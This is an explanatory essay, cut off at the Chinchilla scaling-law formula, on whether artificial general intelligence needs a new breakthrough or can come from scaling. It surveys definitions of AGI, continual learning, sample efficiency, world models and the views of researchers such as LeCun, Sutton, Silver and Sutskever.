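# Does AGI require a breakthrough, and does expecting one make people less worried about AI?

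## What do "AGI", "scaling" and "breakthrough" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some AI researchers expect bigger and better-tuned versions of today's systems to reach AGI, while others think at least one important idea is still missing.

Much of that disagreement is real, but part of it comes from people using the same words for different things. Whether AGI needs a breakthrough depends on what counts as AGI and on how big an idea has to be to count as a breakthrough.

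### How developers make a current model

The best-known AI systems are large language models (LLMs), and most of them use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a large set of simple, connected units. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections, and training means adjusting them.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Developers repeat this over much of the internet and many digitised books. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about whatever the text describes, and models acquire that knowledge in training. They also improve with size. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175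 billion parameters, was far more capable than its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. Scaling, in this sense, means improving a model by adding computing power, data or parameters while keeping the basic method the same.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. At first the reward came mostly from people rating answers, but increasingly it comes from automatic checks. In this version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts coding tasks or mathematical proofs, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The AI publication Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It also notes that most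 of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, and that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right.

Then the developers freeze the weights. A model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but the conversation does not change the weights. This is why continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills and knowledge during use, is one of the most common candidates for the missing idea.

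The last ingredient is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. A model can write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and on hard problems this often improves the answer. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) observe in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that by late 2025 the best models could work on a single problem for hours and reach gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

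"Scaling" can now mean more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or more computing per task. Two people may therefore both be right if one thinks that bigger pretraining runs bring smaller and smaller gains and the other thinks that scaling still works.

### Strict and loose definitions of AGI

Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and ask whether a system like it needs a breakthrough to become AGI.

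On a loose definition, AGI needs nothing more because it is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds this view. He cares about generality and treats the level of intelligence as a separate dimension. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs barely articulate but general. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived, since LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

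*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter bar, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests models with tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, but both got zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on this one would score 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it would still have a kind of amnesia. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, and Hiscott conclude that closing this gap will take a breakthrough.

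Nobody in this example disputes what GPT-5 can do. The answer goes from "no" to "yes" because the definition changed.

Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or efficiency in learning new skills did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The paper is a preprint by one author, who did the scoring himself using evidence from 2024 and 2025 sources. Still, the basic result is hard to dispute, since these definitions measure different things.

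In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The OpenAI results it collects range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so a judgment about AGI depends a good deal on which of these tests one thinks measures general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

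Some definitions are stricter still. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 must then work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nearly every human would fail this test, so someone with that standard in mind may well see more missing pieces than someone thinking of a competent office worker.

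### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose that everyone settled on one definition. They could still disagree about how much has to change before a system meets it, and there are at least four positions to take:

1. Scale alone is enough. Developers need more computing power, data and parameters, and can leave the method as it is.
2. Scale is enough together with ordinary improvements, meaning gains from better engineering, data, training or tools of a kind the field produces every year.
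3. Current methods need one or two big ideas added to them.
4. Something else has to replace current methods.

A breakthrough is a new idea that gives AI an ability that scaling and ordinary improvements would not have given it. AGI requires a breakthrough only on the last two positions. But "scaling is not enough" is true on every position except scale alone, so people with very different views can agree on it.

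An engineer who expects a few more years of routine refinement to produce AGI can accept the sentence, and so can Khoja and Hiscott. They sort advances into three kinds, which roughly match the last three positions on the list: business-as-usual research, "standard breakthroughs", and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think AGI needs business-as-usual work plus one standard breakthrough, in continual learning. Khoja puts the chance of a model scoring above 95% on the strict definition at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

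Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also accepts that AGI requires a breakthrough. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left the company. He then launched AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build systems on a different design. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has raised a similar sum to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. People who accept the claim can thus forecast AGI by 2028 or decide to leave their jobs and pursue a different approach.

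The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is about how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. It compares AI methods to a family tree, where the question becomes how far back the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI would be. LeCun would keep deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) but branch off before LLMs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Even a method that replaced LLMs would probably inherit a lot from existing ones.

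People also disagree about how large a breakthrough the same gap requires. A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which lets a system predict the effects of actions. IntPhys 2 tests for one by having a model judge whether the events in a video are physically plausible. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Such scores show that an ability is missing, but not how large an idea it would take to supply it. LeCun takes weaknesses of this sort as a sign that the design is wrong. Khoja and Hiscott, looking at the same scores, say that ordinary engineering may well fix the weaknesses, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

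Hassabis thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with "some innovation", and he gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. In a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, he says his company's effort is half scaling and half innovation, and he bets that AGI will need both.

### Were the reasoning models of 2024 a breakthrough?

In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people now call reasoning models. Developers trained these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of written steps, and let them use more inference compute to do it. The earlier GPT-4 struggled with simple logic puzzles. On the test of on-the-spot reasoning that Hendrycks and colleagues used, it got 0 of the 10 available percentage points, while GPT-5, a reasoning model, got 7.

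There is a decent case for calling this a breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott use it as their model of a standard breakthrough, and Astral Codex Ten lists it with the transformer and deep learning among only six landmark discoveries since the 1950s. If it was one, the people who said around GPT-4's release in 2023 that something more was needed were right. John D. Cook's blog makes this point and asks where the field would be now if everyone had said three years ago that nothing else was needed.

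But people who were right that a piece was missing were wrong if they expected it to take decades. Developers added it within two years, to the same kind of model that supposedly lacked it.

One can also call the reasoning models an ordinary improvement, because their ingredients were old. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described reinforcement learning algorithms mathematically in the 1980s, DeepMind's AlphaZero used trial and error to master several board games in 2017, and developers were already using human feedback to train chatbots by 2022. The reasoning models also kept the transformer and pretraining. On this reading, the optimists about scaling were right, since current methods kept improving in the usual way. But "ordinary improvement" then includes a change that other people rank with the transformer, which makes the claim that ordinary improvements will be enough much weaker than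 it sounds.

Under this definition, whether a gain counts as a breakthrough depends on how well models would reason by now if developers had only scaled up and refined the old methods. The jump from 0 to 7 does not show this, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. "Small breakthrough" is probably the fairest label, because gains of this kind do not happen every year, but this one added to current methods rather than replacing them.

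It has since become part of those methods, so the question of whether current methods can reach AGI covers more techniques in 2026 than it did in 2023. Sceptics can exploit this by counting each success as one more new idea, and optimists by counting each new idea as a current method once it works.

### Prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), drew an early version of the distinction in 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour but was built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building one at more than 10%, a fairly bold claim at the time.

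Christiano's distinction differs slightly from the ones above because it concerns understanding rather than technique. The reasoning models may have been a breakthrough in what machines could do, but nobody learned what intelligence is from them, so they still count as prosaic. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one possible form of long-term memory is an add-on that lets a model update some of its weights during use, and this would probably be prosaic too. Even Silver's project might qualify. It would replace the LLM, but it relies on reinforcement learning, which Christiano expected developers to use to train a superhuman prosaic system.

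Christiano did not find it comforting that AGI might arrive without a deep new insight, because researchers then could not count on such an insight to make alignment easier. He concluded that they should start working on alignment at once, using the kinds of system that already existed.

### Three separate claims

Astral Codex Ten describes a popular line of thought that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, so it is too far off to worry about. This makes three claims: AGI needs a new idea, AGI is far off, and there is little to worry about. Neither of the last two follows from the one before it without further argument. The missing idea could be found next year. AGI could also be far off even if no idea is missing, if the necessary computing power took decades to build. And a distant danger can still be serious, particularly if preparing for it takes a long time.

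Hassabis thinks that important pieces of AGI are missing, but he also expects it soon and worries about it. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems. In October he said that he expected AGI within two to three years, although as recently as December 2025 he had said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal cites a report that he warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their safety standards.

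It is easy to mistake evidence about one of the claims for evidence about another. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2050 may think an idea is missing or may just expect slow progress. Most public-opinion research has the same limitation because it covers when people expect AGI and how worried they are, but not whether they think it needs a breakthrough.

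## Why do many researchers think current methods lack something essential?

Arguments that AGI needs a new idea usually begin with something that people do easily and models do badly. For example, a new employee gets better at a job over several months, and a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Critics then point to some feature of how developers build models that they think causes the gap and won't change with more scaling. Few people deny that the gap exists, but they disagree about its cause and about whether routine progress will remove that cause anyway.

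### Learning on the job

A model with frozen weights cannot learn anything lasting from its mistakes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. A chatbot that seems to remember a user from last week is only looking up notes in a database.

One remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The traditional objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes weights that older skills depend on, so the network loses those skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the Infinite Faculty blog, argues that researchers focused too much on this problem, partly because they were studying small networks. Large networks forget less, and pretraining reduces forgetting further. Developers already put each model through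 several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one.

The remaining problem is getting new learning to build on old learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her grasp of the earlier ones. Language models have been trained on a huge number of tasks, but they do not reliably get this benefit in an entirely new field.

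AI companies hope that models can keep learning without any change to their weights. Within a session, a model can learn from whatever is in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this hope in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a context window could hold all six months. A model can also write notes for itself, and retrieval software can search a collection of documents and paste the relevant ones into the window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do this well by rewarding notes that help on later tasks and penalizing long ones, though its author had not yet tried it.

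For a lot of office work this may be enough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading the documentation once. But Patel doubts that the approach would work for everything people learn at work. Performance tends to drop in very long contexts, and a store of text that grows with every user and every month eventually becomes unmanageable. He also thinks the companies are wasting their best data. Between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that is where a model's real mistakes show up, yet none of that work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

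### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, raises a more basic objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He argues that notes and long contexts help a model keep track of information, which is different from building new knowledge. In his view, notes could not replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a leading expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

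Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, and people learn continually, so one might expect a good enough imitator to pick up continual learning too. Byrnes tests this idea on a simple case. A program learns the Atari game *Breakout* from scratch over a million steps, using a learning rule that keeps changing its weights. Developers train a transformer to predict the program's next move throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's weights.

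To keep imitating the program as it improves, the transformer would have to work out how a different learning rule changes a different network over a vast number of updates. Its own weights would stay fixed, so it could use only the temporary activity that each new input sets off. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice, because the only realistic way to find out what a million steps of learning produce is to run them, and a system that runs them is learning rather than imitating.

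In a second thought experiment about notes, Byrnes imagines that developers remove every trace of linear algebra from the training data and then put several textbooks on it in the context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so a reader has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. The model processes the textbooks with the same weights each time it produces a token, and each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take from one idea to the next. Any notes it has written are just more text in a subject it does not understand, whereas a student can use her notes because her brain has changed since she opened the book.

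One reader replied that the limit on steps applies to a single pass but not to a long chain of them. A model can write out what its last layers computed, and its first layers can then process that text on the next pass. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might get good at writing explanations suited to how it processes text. He also thought that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, since models already know so much. He agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning.

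Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are predicting its result. Byrnes claims only that language models will not get continual learning by imitation, not that they can never reach superintelligence, as his title might suggest. He expects somebody to invent a proper algorithm for continual learning eventually. Developers are already trying to write new knowledge into models' weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana released a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to the model's weights. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, while *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based methods may be closer than people assume.

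The Infinite Faculty essay leaves open whether combining notes, retrieval and regular retraining would be enough. So far, cost and technical difficulty have held this back more than any proof that it fails. If the combination works, one of the most popular candidates for a breakthrough will turn out to be an ordinary improvement.

### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. Transformer illustrates the gap between people and AI with driving. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised driving before a learner can get a licence. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 100,000 times as much practice on the road. That overstates the gap somewhat, because Waymo's cars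 keep adding miles after they have learned to drive.

The gap is similarly large for language. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though his figures are consistent with anything from 50,000-fold upwards.

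Models still need data after pretraining. Companies pay lawyers to write realistic securities filings and other specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill takes hundreds of these experts. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

Inefficient training could prevent AGI because, for some skills, the data do not exist and practice is slow. Patel accepts that for common tasks even very wasteful training can pay for itself, since a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding problem in parallel, each in an identical copy of the software. But they cannot all run the same election campaign, and nobody can replay the campaign to see which decision won it. Recordings of psychotherapy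 are scarce for privacy reasons, as *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) notes, so a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a student therapist may never get them.

That essay also claims that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but this claim now looks outdated. The Infinite Faculty essay accepts that language models have recently appeared to reach new insights, even though they learn new fields less efficiently than a mathematician would. Poor sample efficiency evidently does not rule out original work, at least in fields with plenty of text to learn from.

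#### Are people pretrained too?

A common reply is that the comparison with a learner driver is unfair, because she has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and evolution prepared her brain before that. On this view, her 50 hours of practice are like the short final stage of a model's training, and pretraining on trillions of tokens is the model's substitute for evolution and those 16 years.

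*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* supports this reply with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They had people play a simple video game, then removed cues that players normally rely on, such as by making useful objects look like plain blocks. When the main object cues were all masked, people explored almost at random and took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. Much of what looked like fast learning was knowledge they already had. A trained language model has a similar advantage and can often pick up a new notation from one example.

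Size may explain part of the driving gap too. Tesla's current car computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion connections between its cells. Treating a connection as a parameter is crude, but larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so a model small enough to fit in a car needs more miles of driving data to perform as well as a larger one.

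These replies explain only part of the gap. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now works on superintelligence at his company SSI, says evolution probably gave people a lot of help with vision and movement. But he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that evolution is unlikely to explain how people learn mathematics or programming, because these skills are so recent. People are good at learning them too, so he suspects that people simply have a better way of learning. Patel adds that the human genome is far too small to store anything like a pretrained model, whose weights take up terabytes. He also notes that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are no less intelligent.

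Making models larger does not look like a full answer either. In the usual formulas for how models improve with scale, adding parameters reduces one source of error and adding data reduces another, so even an infinitely large model would still need data. Patel calculates that such a model would need only about ten times less data than current models, while people need thousands to millions of times less.

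To make the comparison as fair as he can, Byrnes allows a learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading before it starts to drive. He argues that if an algorithm could then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours, somebody would have used it by now, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. In reply, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing but does not expect them to look very different from existing ones. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how big the missing ideas are, which comparing driving hours cannot settle.

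### World models

Yann LeCun thinks the problem begins with what models are trained to predict. A language model predicts the next word and a video generator predicts pixels, but much of that detail has nothing to do with what happens next. In a film of a car driving past a row of trees, the flutter of each leaf is almost impossible to predict and useless for working out where the car is going.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unnecessary detail, then predicts the description of a missing or later part of the scene. Training compares the predicted description with the actual one instead of comparing pixels, so the system can ignore the leaves and still predict the car correctly. Transformer reports that a robot running on V-JEPA 2, a version that Meta built, moved objects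 on command that it had not seen before.

The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik that divides learning into two systems. One learns by watching, which works well at scale but doesn't show what causes what. The other learns by acting, which does show this but takes an enormous number of attempts. People combine the two all the time, and the paper proposes a controller that would switch between them. Engineers now do this switching by hand when they collect new data and retrain a model that has failed in unfamiliar conditions.

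A system with a good world model could predict the results of an action before taking it. LeCun hopes this would extend beyond physical tasks. An office worker launching a product in a new country, for example, breaks the job into steps and considers what each would lead to. Advocates of world models suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks like this because they represent cause and effect poorly.

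Experiments can partly answer whether a language model can develop a world model by itself, but the two that Transformer describes suggest different answers. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. When they examined the network's internal activity, they found that learning to predict moves had been enough to produce a model of the board, which the network was using to choose moves.

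In the later experiment, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the directions almost perfectly, but the map implicit in their internal representations contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible features. Such a model might well go wrong as soon as a closed road forced it off the routes it was trained on.

Together the experiments show that a next-token predictor can acquire a coherent world model but does not always do so, even when its predictions are highly accurate. The Othello result conflicts with LeCun's strongest claim, that the design rules out world models. The New York result supports the weaker claim that text prediction is an unreliable way to get them. Both experiments used transformers trained for a single narrow purpose, so they provide little evidence about how well a much larger model with broader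 training would do.

There is also good evidence that a learned world model reduces the amount of data a system needs. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned from recorded play how the game *Minecraft* works and then practised inside its own predictions. It obtained diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row, without playing the actual game during training, and it did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. This supports LeCun's case for world models but not his case against current designs, because Dreamer 4 is built on a transformer. Waymo and Tesla also train their driving systems inside learned simulators, but those systems still need far more experience than a teenager learning to drive.

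General-purpose world models remain crude. Google's Genie 3 turns a text description into an interactive scene, but an agent can stay in it for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, called today's versions "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The field hopes to get past scaling, but its models will need much more data to improve, which is itself a form of scaling. The ideal data is first-person video of everyday tasks, so startups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do the laundry.

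### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton thinks the basic mistake is relying on human data. In a podcast interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks learning that stops is hardly learning at all. In his view, an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts, and its training never ends.

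His argument rests on what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. Freezing the weights guarantees that the picture goes out of date. More text written by people does not help for long. According to the episode's summary, the two consider synthetic data (training data that AI systems generate) "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models cover about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, and they aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

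David Silver, who studied under Sutton, has the best evidence that this kind of learning can work. His AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without training on any human games. Systems that copy people may have trouble getting much better than them, and learning from results removes that limit. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the same approach will lead to superintelligence.

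Chess was a good place to start because AlphaZero could easily play tens of millions of games against itself, and the rules always determined who had won. A company entering a new market gets one attempt, and it may not learn for years whether a particular decision was good. Patel raises the same lack of repeatable practice as an objection to current methods, and it is at least as serious a problem for a system that starts with no human knowledge.

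The model also learns very little from the result of each attempt. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. If the model writes more than 10,000 tokens before it gets that result, it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token, the figure that *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives for training on long chains of reasoning. In pretraining, by contrast, the model can learn from every token.

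Sutskever expects a partial fix from value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Likewise, a model that recognises a dead end after a thousand steps could learn from it straight away. But he thinks value functions would only make reinforcement learning faster, and that anything they can do is possible without them. They would be an ordinary improvement, useful for both Silver's project and language models.

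### Symbols and new concepts

Unlike LeCun, Sutton and Silver, Gary Marcus does not trust large neural networks to learn what they need. He has argued for decades that networks trained on examples have trouble with rules that hold for every case. Someone who understands multiplication can apply it to numbers they have never seen, and an ordinary computer program always does so because it follows explicit steps for manipulating symbols. A network may instead learn patterns that work only for numbers like those in its training data. Marcus therefore wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

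Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, is more concerned with invention. He told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He thinks the human mind keeps revising a graph of concepts, so it can form new ones, as people once did with number and entropy. A language model can recombine what it has stored, but it cannot add to the graph while its weights and design are fixed. Cao wants to give the model an explicit structure of concepts that it can change after deployment.

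In an early demonstration by his company, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says the system produced a successful layered design modelled on butterfly wings. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had published work on such structures for decades, so the idea may well have been in the training data. The demonstration therefore does not settle whether a hybrid system can invent concepts that a language model cannot. Showing that would require a concept that was demonstrably absent from the training data, which is difficult to find when the data include much of the internet.

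Symbolic AI also has a poor record by itself. In the 1970s researchers interviewed doctors and turned their knowledge of bacterial infections into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. It left out everything the doctors knew but could not put into words. Cao and Marcus want to combine symbols with neural networks to avoid this, but they still have to show that the symbolic part adds something a larger network would not learn.

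### An age of research

Sutskever's criticism carries particular weight because his own work helped start the age of scaling. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried out many ideas, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when they scaled up one recipe. Companies liked the recipe because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Now, he told Patel, the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He does not believe another hundred-fold increase in scale would transform everything.

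He is most bothered by how badly models generalise. They get excellent scores on hard tests. Yet when a user asks them to fix a bug, they introduce a second one, and when asked to fix the second, they bring back the first. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well and will probably have the better career. Models end up like the first student partly because companies design training tasks with the public tests in mind.

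Sutskever also thinks the term AGI has misled people. Humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning on the job. So he imagines a superintelligence more as a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn any job than as a finished mind that can already do them all. By that standard, a model with frozen weights fails no matter how much it knows. Someone who cares only about the work a model can do might not require continual learning.

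He cites people as evidence that a better method exists, since they show that such learning is possible. He says he has opinions about the principle behind it but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the idea he thinks is missing is a large one, or whether it would work.

### What the critics disagree about

Several of these researchers have founded companies on their diagnoses, and investors have given some of them a great deal of money:

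| Critic | What they think is missing | Company and money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A world model that predicts abstract states and the effects of actions | AMI Labs, over $1 billion |
| David Silver | Intelligence learned by trial and error, without imitating people | Ineffable Intelligence, over $1 billion |
| Richard Sutton | Learning from experience that never stops | Oak Lab |
| Yuan Cao | Explicit concepts that a system can revise | Unreasonable Labs, $13.5 million |
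| Ilya Sutskever | An undisclosed principle that would let models generalise as people do | SSI, $3 billion |

Other companies are also developing world models. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in 2026, and Odyssey raised $310 million.

The diagnoses are hard to reconcile. Cao wants to build in a structure modelled on human thought, but Sutton argues in his famous essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more computing power usually beat such attempts. Silver wants to do without human examples, while the world-model companies are paying people to film their chores. Sutton doubts that any simulator can match the real world, but World Labs and Odyssey make simulated worlds. Cao would keep the language model in his system, whereas LeCun and Silver want to start from something else.

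This disagreement makes it hard to be confident in any particular remedy. Someone who believes AGI needs symbols has to explain why LeCun, Silver and Sutton are wrong not to want them, and supporters of every other remedy in the table face the same problem.

The looser claim that something is missing could be true even though the five critics disagree about what it is. Suppose each has a 30% chance of being right that their ingredient is necessary and that ordinary improvements will not supply it. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one critic is right would be 83%. But they are not independent, because nearly all the arguments rest on the observation that people learn more from less data. If ordinary improvements can close that gap, most of the arguments fail together. In the extreme case, where all five critics are right or wrong together, the probability is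 only 30%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why five critics provide more evidence than one, though much less than five independent critics would.

The overlap could also mean that less is missing than the table suggests. A system that learned well from a few examples could also learn a job in a few weeks and adapt when conditions changed. One idea might then satisfy several critics, including some who had been looking for it elsewhere.

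Nobody has built a rival system that does general work better than a language model. Such a system would be far stronger evidence for the critics than any of these arguments. Ineffable Intelligence has no product yet, and Cameron puts current world models at the level of a language model from 2019. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. So far, the critics have better evidence that current methods lack something than that their own methods can supply it. They could still be right, since most of their companies are new and have spent far less on their methods than others have on language models.

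Even critics who agree that something fundamental is missing can expect very different futures. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm might need only one consumer gaming chip to produce human-level AGI. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at the same gap in sample efficiency and concludes that AGI is not near, because nobody knows how to close that gap.

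## Why do others think scaling and ordinary improvements will be enough?

A person can agree that models learn inefficiently and keep nothing from their work with users, and still expect current methods to reach AGI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models get predictably better as developers add computing power, parameters and data.
2. They also pick up abilities that nobody trained them for directly.
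3. The things they still do badly look like problems that ordinary engineering can solve.
4. Developers can get the chips, power, data and money for a lot more scaling.

Few people who hold this view think scale alone will be enough. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models and anything like them are a dead end.

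### Where the idea came from

Richard Sutton argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that AI researchers kept building expert knowledge into their programs, and that more general methods that could use more computing power kept overtaking those programs. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in what they know. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves on special hardware beat programs designed around what chess masters know. An article on the economics site Econlib describes the same pattern in language, where GPT-3 outdid systems full of linguistic rules, and in vision, where large networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

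The writer Gwern Branwen went further in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), an essay about GPT-3. He argued that intelligence may be little more than simple units and a simple learning rule, applied to varied data at enormous scale. On this view, a large enough network develops sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to keep reducing its errors. GPT-3 impressed him because it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, even though OpenAI had built it mostly by enlarging GPT-2.

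Branwen also suggested why small reductions in error might matter so much. A model that learns to predict text first masters spelling and common words, then grammar. To remove the harder errors that remain, it has to get facts, motives and logic right.

Sutton now doubts that language models will lead to AGI. This is consistent with his essay "The Bitter Lesson", since he regards imitating human text as another way of relying on human knowledge. The essay leaves open which general method will win, so an optimist about language models needs something closer to Branwen's claim.

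Patel also mentions evidence from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, which suggests that it evolved largely through the enlargement of an existing design. But rodent brains gain far fewer neurons as they grow, so a design that scaled well had to evolve before size could help. The comparison supports the case for scaling AI only if the transformer also scales well.

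### The scaling law

The best evidence for the first step is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that this equation fitted their results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

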